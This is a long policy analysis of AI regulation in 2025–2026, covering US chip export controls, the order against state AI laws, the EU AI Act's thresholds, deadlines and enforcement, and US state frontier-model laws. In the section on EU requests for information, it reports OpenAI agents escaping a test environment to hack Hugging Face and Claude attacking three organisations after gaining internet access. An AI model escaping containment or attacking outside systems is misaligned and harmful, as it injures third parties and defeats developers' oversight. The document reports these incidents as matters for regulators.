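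A waiting period before an import limit gives buyers a reason to stock up. BIS seems to have anticipated this, because it said it would count exports from 1 January, two weeks before publication. But the legal text counted only computing power "licensed" to each country since the start of 2025, so a chip that needed no licence before 15 May might not have counted. Buyers who relied on the text therefore had a reason to buy before that date. Demand for AI chips was growing anyway, so higher sales in those months would not prove that buyers were trying to beat the deadline.

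Nvidia and Oracle criticised the rule and warned that it would push foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, objected that it put Israel in the same group as Yemen. In April seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to scrap it, also citing Chinese competition. The Biden administration expected other countries to accept conditions in return for American chips, and even to sign agreements for more of them, while critics expected those countries to buy elsewhere. The caps never came into use, so neither expectation was tested.

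The Trump administration confirmed about a week before the deadline that it would drop the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a press release of 13 May, said the agency had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, though the new administration had its own reasons to describe their reaction this way. On the same day BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, so it evidently also took the Chinese alternative seriously.

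### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS promised to publish a regulation formally cancelling the rule, and a replacement later. It did neither for a year and a half. In June 2025 the trade consultant Felice Laird, a former Commerce official, told one of the department's advisory committees that she would advise clients to comply with the rules as published. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). Her caution made sense, because a company that exported without a required licence was breaking a rule still in force, with only a press release to protect it.

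The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that press release a year later. Federal agencies must send every new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then reject it through a fast procedure. Commerce argued that it had announced only the beginning of a process. It had published two versions of the release, one saying it had "announced" the rescission and the other saying it had "initiated" the rescission.

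The GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) accepted this argument about the rescission, because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out, but rejected the argument about enforcement. The decision not to enforce was final, applied to everyone and changed what companies had to do in practice, so it was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. The GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion rule remained legally in effect, though Commerce continued not to enforce it.

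Disagreement over what should replace it may have caused part of the delay. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. BIS issued a new rule on 15 November 2026, and said the text was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

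The new rule took effect on 19 November and formally cancelled the old one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It has no country caps, but exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about 760 H100s, to companies from China and certain other countries. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will reach prohibited users.

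### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It aims to stop states from regulating AI in ways the administration considers burdensome, at least until Congress passes a national standard. States had begun to pass such laws, including California's and New York's on frontier developers. The order describes AI development as a race with foreign adversaries that American companies will lose if they have to follow 50 sets of rules.

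| Who had to act | Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 | No sign of a lawsuit by June |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed |
| Commerce Department | Make states with those laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Missed |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; out by August |
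| Federal Communications Commission | Start considering a national reporting standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Waiting on the list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a national law to Congress | No date | Published |

Three items were due on 11 March. More than a month later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that none had appeared. The FTC said its statement would come out "very soon", and Commerce did not reply. Axios also noted that the agencies had little time to develop new policies that would survive in court.

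Most of the plan had to wait for Commerce's list. The broadband conditions apply to states whose laws are on the list, the task force was supposed to receive cases from it, and the communications commission's deadline depends on it. The legislative recommendation did not need the list and was released, but it was only four pages long and closer to a set of priorities than a bill.

By August the FTC had issued its statement, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as a warning that companies may be deceiving customers if they steer a model's answers without saying so, even to comply with a state law. Congress has not supplied the national standard. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The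 draft had stalled by August.

The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) found that, six months after the order, the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state or withheld money. State lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and some of the sponsors were Republicans. The order still had some effects that did not require an agency to meet a deadline. Some Republican leaders cited it when they blocked bills, and Axios reported that the White House was intervening directly in Republican states to change bills it disliked.

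### Why agencies can be late and companies usually cannot

Under Section 9(c), Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so an AI developer counting on the list of state laws could not sue Commerce for failing to publish it. The order also contains no penalty. The president can complain to the head of an agency or dismiss them, but he may not want to embarrass his own officials. A deadline in a statute is somewhat stronger, because a court can sometimes order a late agency to act.

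An exporter that ignores a licence requirement can face civil or criminal proceedings, but under the export control law only Commerce investigates violations and enforces the rules. When it decided not to enforce the Diffusion rule, no other authority could step in, so the deadline for companies had no more force than if the department had repealed it. Companies that had spent money preparing for 15 May were worse off than those that had waited. Companies may therefore be slower to prepare for the next such date, especially if an election or a change of policy could come first.

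The November 2026 rule gives data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule neither defines "significant" for this purpose nor identifies the prohibition that the licence would lift. The firm also doubts that BIS has clear authority over remote access, since the agency had previously asked Congress for a law on it. Data centres must have obtained the licence by the deadline, not just applied for one, so meeting it depends partly on how quickly BIS works.

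## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and its moving dates

The European Union set its AI deadlines in a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. To move or drop a date, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to amend the law. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, could drop its chip export caps on its own. Parliament and the Council moved the dates for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants, in 2026. The amendment took effect six days before the first of those rules would have applied. The rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as chatbots, kept their original dates.

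### How a model crosses the threshold

The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* classifies general-purpose models as having "systemic risk" if they have "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

This classification determines how much a provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, has to do. Every provider must document its model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an open licence can excuse a provider from some of the paperwork,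 unless the model is in the systemic-risk group.

The basic duties apply from a much lower compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). At the chip rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000.

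Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will pass it. The two weeks usually start before the provider passes the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, developers have to reserve computing power long before a training run, so they know in advance how large the run will be. If a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 x 10^25 FLOP between April and July, its notice is due by 15 March, before training begins.

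With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Presumably a developer whose expensive training run produced a weak model could make this argument. The provider has to prove its case, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk group.

The Commission can also add a model to the group on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model used less compute than the threshold. This covers small but dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss. A provider that disagrees must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

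The EU's compute threshold is more than the initial filter that Heim and Koessler had in mind. If a provider offers no rebuttal, all the systemic-risk duties apply, even if no one has tested the model. But those duties are mostly testing and risk reduction, so how much a provider must do still depends on what the tests find.

### A number the Commission can change

In the passage that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the preamble calls the threshold "initial" and says it should change along with the technology. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. The article sets no date for a review, so the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

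The Commission makes changes by adopting a delegated act, a type of EU rule that doesn't need the full legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. They can also revoke the Commission's power. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the high-risk rules, kept these controls. If the largest training runs grow 5x a year, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 in three months and 2.2 in six. The procedure is therefore quick enough to keep up with this growth if the Commission uses it.

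The compute threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the version of the Act in force from 27 July 2026, although the largest training runs had probably passed ten times that level more than a year earlier.

The number of models above the threshold is uncertain. Kumar and Manning started from roughly 30 in their 2025 forecast. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, attributes a count of 12 "notable" models to Epoch AI's database in April 2026, but gives "30+" on another page. A finished model cannot drop below the threshold, so if there were 30 in 2025, there cannot have been only 12 a year later. The lower figure probably reflects a narrower definition, so at least 30 is the safer estimate.

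Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list may differ from outside estimates because it can include models below the threshold that the Commission has designated, and it leaves out models above it whose providers have successfully argued for an exception.

### The timetable

The Act's duties begin on different dates for different products. The amending law changed some of these dates in July 2026.

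| Current date | What applies from then | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models released from that day on | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems released before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
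| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

For the first year, providers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. This gave both sides time to prepare, but it also let a provider ignore the rules until August 2026 without risking an immediate fine.

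Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 does not have to comply until 2 August 2027. The largest training runs will probably be far bigger by then, so these older models will matter much less. The cut-off also gave developers with a model nearly ready in July 2025 a reason to rush, since releasing it a few days early could gain them two years.

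Article 111 does not specify what happens when a company takes a model released before the cut-off and releases its own modified version afterwards. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* works through two easy cases. If the original and the modified version both came out before the cut-off, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both came out after it, both must comply at once.

### The code of practice

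The duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the EU planned a code of practice to translate them into concrete steps. Independent experts wrote it, with consultations. It was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. The Commission formally approved it on 1 August, one day before the duties began, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose AI Obligations Under the EU AI Act Kick in* (2025).

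The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission promised less paperwork and more legal certainty to companies that sign and follow the code.

A company that follows one of the EU's official technical standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Codes of practice do not create this presumption, according to the preamble to the amending law. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that it has broken the law.

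OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. Mistral signed although it had not published a safety framework under the Seoul pledge by the end of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security in 2025, and Meta refused to sign. Both still have to comply with the Act, but they must show their compliance in some other way for the parts they did not sign.

| Developer | Position on the code in 2025 | Publicly known EU action by early December 2026 |
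|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Requests for information about escaped AI agents; formal proceedings reportedly planned |
| Google | Signed | Questions about "nudification" apps under another law, the Digital Services Act |
| Microsoft, Mistral | Signed | None that names them |
| xAI | Signed one chapter | Investigation of X, the social network that offers xAI's Grok, under the Digital Services Act |
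| Meta | Refused | Questions about "nudification" apps under the Digital Services Act |

OpenAI and Anthropic faced scrutiny even though they signed, and the Commission has not publicly punished Meta for refusing. But the Commission does not name most of the companies it writes to under the AI Act, so Meta and xAI may have received undisclosed requests. The actions in the table were also responses to particular incidents and apps, so they show little about how the Commission treats companies that did not sign.

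### Late standards and the Omnibus

High-risk systems have no equivalent of the code. Their providers were supposed to rely on technical standards, which turn requirements such as accuracy or human oversight into procedures engineers can follow. The standards were not ready in time for the original date of 2 August 2026.

Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing national regulators. Fifteen months later, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed theirs, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. The Commission sent letters urging them to act.

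During 2025 companies campaigned for the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. The European Commission at first refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began in August. In November the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It said it had held a public consultation, a call for evidence, a panel of smaller companies and a "reality check" in which companies described their experience with the Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the package was partly meant to let companies see the standards and guidelines before the requirements applied.

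Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council adopted the resulting law on 29 June (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026). The EU published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

Until then, the old date was still the law. Companies could trust the political agreement and stop preparing, at a small risk that a late dispute would leave them with full obligations in August, or they could keep spending money on work that became less urgent. Exporters had faced a similar choice before the Diffusion rule's deadline, but they had to rely on a press release, whereas the EU changed its law before the date arrived.

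The amending law attributes the delay to missing standards and guidance and to missing national authorities. According to the law, keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. This is plausible, since a company without standards has to guess what an inspector will accept. Public bodies' delays thus became the official reason for postponing companies' duties. Companies had also campaigned for a delay, and it is hard to tell how much that contributed.

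A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The amending law confirms that once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit of a given type and model, it can go on selling identical ones without new obligations. This exemption has no general end date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The 16-month delay therefore permanently exempts standalone systems that companies launch during those months and leave largely unchanged, which gives companies a reason to launch before 2 December 2027.

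AI products usually change often, and a significant redesign ends the exemption, so the effect may be small for software that companies keep updating. It is probably larger for systems that customers buy once and use for years.

### Conditional and fixed dates

When duties depend on standards that do not exist yet, lawmakers can fix a start date or have the duties begin a set number of months after the standards are ready. They can also combine the two by adding a latest possible date to the conditional start. The adopted law fixes two dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and neither depends on the standards being ready.

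Suppose a conditional rule gave companies six months from the day the standards were ready:

| Standards ready | Duties begin under the conditional rule | With 2 December 2027 as the latest date | Fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2028 | 1 September 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

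A purely conditional date always gives companies time to read the standards first, and it protects the public sooner if the standards arrive early. But companies cannot plan budgets or product launches around a date that nobody knows. Somebody also has to declare that the standards are ready, and companies can lobby over that decision. Company experts help to write technical standards, so they could postpone their employers' obligations by working slowly.

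A latest date limits how long the delay can last. But in the last row of the table, it leads to the same problem the EU had in 2026, when duties were about to begin and there were no standards to explain them.

With a fixed date, everyone knows when to be ready, and slow work on the standards does not automatically postpone the rules. But if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to either enforce rules that companies can't easily interpret or pass another amendment. They chose an amendment last time, so a company deciding in early 2027 how much to spend on preparations may reasonably expect another. If many companies expect one, few will be ready, which would be an argument for further delay.

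The amending law is meant to prevent this by setting deadlines for the Commission too. The Commission must publish guidelines for high-risk systems in products by 1 August 2027, and specify where existing product laws already give enough protection by 2 August. Guidance on monitoring systems after their sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Whether the Commission meets these deadlines will give companies an early indication of whether December 2027 is realistic, but the companies' own deadlines would not move if it missed them.

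Late guidance need not postpone a duty. The code of practice was about two months late, but the duties for general-purpose models still began on time. However, providers had a usable text three weeks before that date, and nobody could fine them for another year. When standards are late, keeping the date and following it with a period without fines may be better than moving the date, because the duties are in force and companies have to start work on them.

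### Powers and fines

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman pointed out that the Office can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

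The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission has shown it is willing to impose fines of about this size. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

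Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. Just before enforcement began, the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies from around the world, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story published by KIRO 7. The office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter more than the extra staff if the most serious problems occur inside companies before a model reaches the public.

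The July 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office more detailed powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot. Officials can enter offices in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company under investigation offers commitments to fix a problem, the Office can make them legally binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. Breaking a binding commitment can lead to a fine and to daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

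This procedure makes a company's own promise enforceable, with an outside judge and a penalty. The European Union also requires the Office to publish the main content of each such decision and the company's name. But the procedure is available only after the Office opens an investigation, so a company has little reason to bind itself this way beforehand.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026 and describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers, reportedly including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken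 part in informal talks with it.

Arab48 instead reports that the replies from the 30-odd companies concerned safety and security. Mondaq's account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and explains why the second group was so large. The requests do not mean the companies have done anything wrong. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined, and if the answers are not good enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission says it is building its own secure test environments for such evaluations.

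The second set of requests suggests that, during the year without enforcement, more than 30 companies did not publish a summary that the law already required for new models. Some of them may have had only older models, for which the summary is not due until August 2027.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the escaped agents

The most serious case so far began with incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained internet access during security tests and attacked three organisations. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner had connected Claude to the real internet instead of a simulation.

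Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October, and the AI Office then asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information. Formally, the Commission had only asked questions, though several outlets called this an investigation, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It received the answers on 24 November.

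Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had not fined any company under the AI Act.

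Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act has exemptions for research and for work on a model before its release, and the agents were being tested. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which in the official's view had happened with Hugging Face.

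The same result could also follow from the duty of providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument does not depend on where the victim was, but it is probably easier to make about a model already on the EU market than about one the company has never released.

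The threshold's usefulness also depends on whether the safety duties apply before a model goes on sale. Providers have to notify the Commission of a large training run before it finishes, so the Act clearly covers some of what happens before release. If the safety duties began only at release, the Commission would know about the most powerful models early but could do little about accidents during their development. The companies might have to settle the question in court, which could take years.

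Even without a court case, the procedure is slow compared with the pace of AI development. About five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission had not formally opened a case. In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The ban of 2 December 2026

The law that delayed the high-risk rules also added a ban with a much shorter deadline. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or operate AI systems in the EU that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers acted after Grok, on the social network X, briefly let users generate sexualised pictures of real people.

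The EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes covers systems built to make them. It also covers general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A provider with adequate safeguards does not break the law merely because one user gets around them, but it must correct misuse it learns about. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum for general-purpose models.

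The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day, according to UA.News. The operators of such sites may have no office or assets in Europe, so the threat of a fine may do little to deter them. Enforcement against them depends partly on the national authorities, some of which do not exist yet.

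On the same day, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they stop such apps from spreading. It used the Digital Services Act, an older law that already gave it authority over large platforms. These companies help people find the apps and are easier to reach than anonymous website owners. Removing an app from the main stores could quickly cut its audience, even if the website stays online.

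The guidance on the ban is also late. The Commission has published only draft guidelines on how to interpret it and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect.

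## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have turned the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though the main duties in SB 315 begin a year later. The laws require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leave most of its content to the developer. A company can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework.

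### Whom the laws cover

SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. "Large" frontier developers, which have more duties, are those that, with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

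The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two tests. Illinois modelled its law on California's and has the same revenue test, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's. Illinois will also require large developers to register, according to Carahsoft, a technology vendor.

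| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | From the start | From the start | From 1 January 2028 |
| Registration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
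| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 x 10^26 operations in 2027 and earns $200 million that year. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the run would cost about $140 million, which investors could pay before the company had many customers. When the start-up releases the model, California and New York require it to publish a short report covering, for example, the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. It also has to report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It does not have to adopt a safety framework or publish risk assessments.

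Neither law sets a fine for a start-up that ignores these duties, because the penalty clauses cover only large developers. California employees who report dangers can sue over retaliation, as Wilson Sonsini notes, but the state could not use SB 53 to fine the start-up for hiding an incident. If the start-up's revenue rises to $600 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029. The Illinois audit duty applies 90 days later, on 1 April.

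The revenue test exempts small companies from the paperwork, though their models could be as dangerous as a large company's. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that another law might then be needed.

The compute threshold could also change. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature would have to amend the law to make any change, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. Outsiders often cannot tell which models SB 53 covers, because the public report on a new model does not have to include its training compute.

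### Reports and incidents

California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree. New York's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A summary for January to March 2027 would therefore be due by 30 April.

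The two states differ more on incident reporting. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If engineers find strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and the company finishes its investigation on 20 March, New York's deadline is 4 March. In California, the company could try to argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would give it until 4 April. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

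The definition of an incident is narrow. Most of the listed events involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face could therefore fall outside the reporting duty if it injured nobody and the agents did not deceive OpenAI.

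States can still respond to such attacks under older laws. A few have filed or are considering cases over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In these and other AI cases, attorneys general have generally relied on consumer protection law.

### Answering for a self-written framework

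Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework has to address ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. If the developer does not follow its framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. This is more direct than enforcing a voluntary promise, which depended on a court finding negligence or false advertising.

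But SB 53 sets few minimum standards for what the company writes. For example, a framework has to describe how the company approaches thresholds, but the company chooses the thresholds. The company can also weaken the framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could drop a safeguard on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July.

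This gives companies a reason to promise less. A prosecutor could prove that a company broke a specific promise, such as to run a test before every release, but not a vague promise to test "as appropriate." Because each company writes its own framework, the one that promises the most takes on the most legal risk.

Anthropic may have acted on this incentive. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of using its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in the voluntary policy, and two months later it dropped the promise to pause. Its use of a separate framework fits the incentive well but does not prove the motive. But other companies, such as xAI, published fuller frameworks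 as the legal deadlines approached. The law may get more out of developers that had promised little than out of those that had promised a lot.

A very general framework might satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

The penalties are small for the largest companies. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's yearly revenue was approaching $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU could fine a company with that revenue up to $600 million. A single release might involve several violations, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them.

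Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended the lack of detailed standards, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know which standards are best. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards but thinks companies should not write them either. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. For AI, the government could similarly define the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to develop the methods. Companies would then have less incentive to promise less, since they would no longer choose their own minimum. Nobody has yet set up such a body.

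### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

About a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first allegation of a breach, saying that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and denied that the model's "High" cybersecurity rating alone required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims.

OpenAI seems to have anticipated the objection in its safety report. It wrote in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the framework was unambiguous.

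OpenAI read the duty as also depending on long-range autonomy, which the company could not reliably measure. That is a weakness in the framework whichever reading is correct, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess their thresholds.

OpenAI decided before the release what its threshold meant and whether the model had crossed it. A court can later disagree under SB 53, but only if the attorney general brings a case. The Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty, and the law does not require the attorney general to investigate its allegation or reply. In a lawsuit, the state would have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex took more than 10^26 operations to train and that the framework in question was the one OpenAI used to comply with SB 53. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might not be a sufficient defence, because the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith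 but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

The dispute over Google's Deep Think upgrade a week later raises a similar problem. Seven days after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. But the developer's framework also describes how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the company again makes the first judgment.

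### Auditors in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law and their framework requirements. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

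An auditor with access to internal records could have examined OpenAI's reading of its framework. But the audit happens only once a year, so it may not stop a release that breaks the framework. Auditing also does little about weak promises. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

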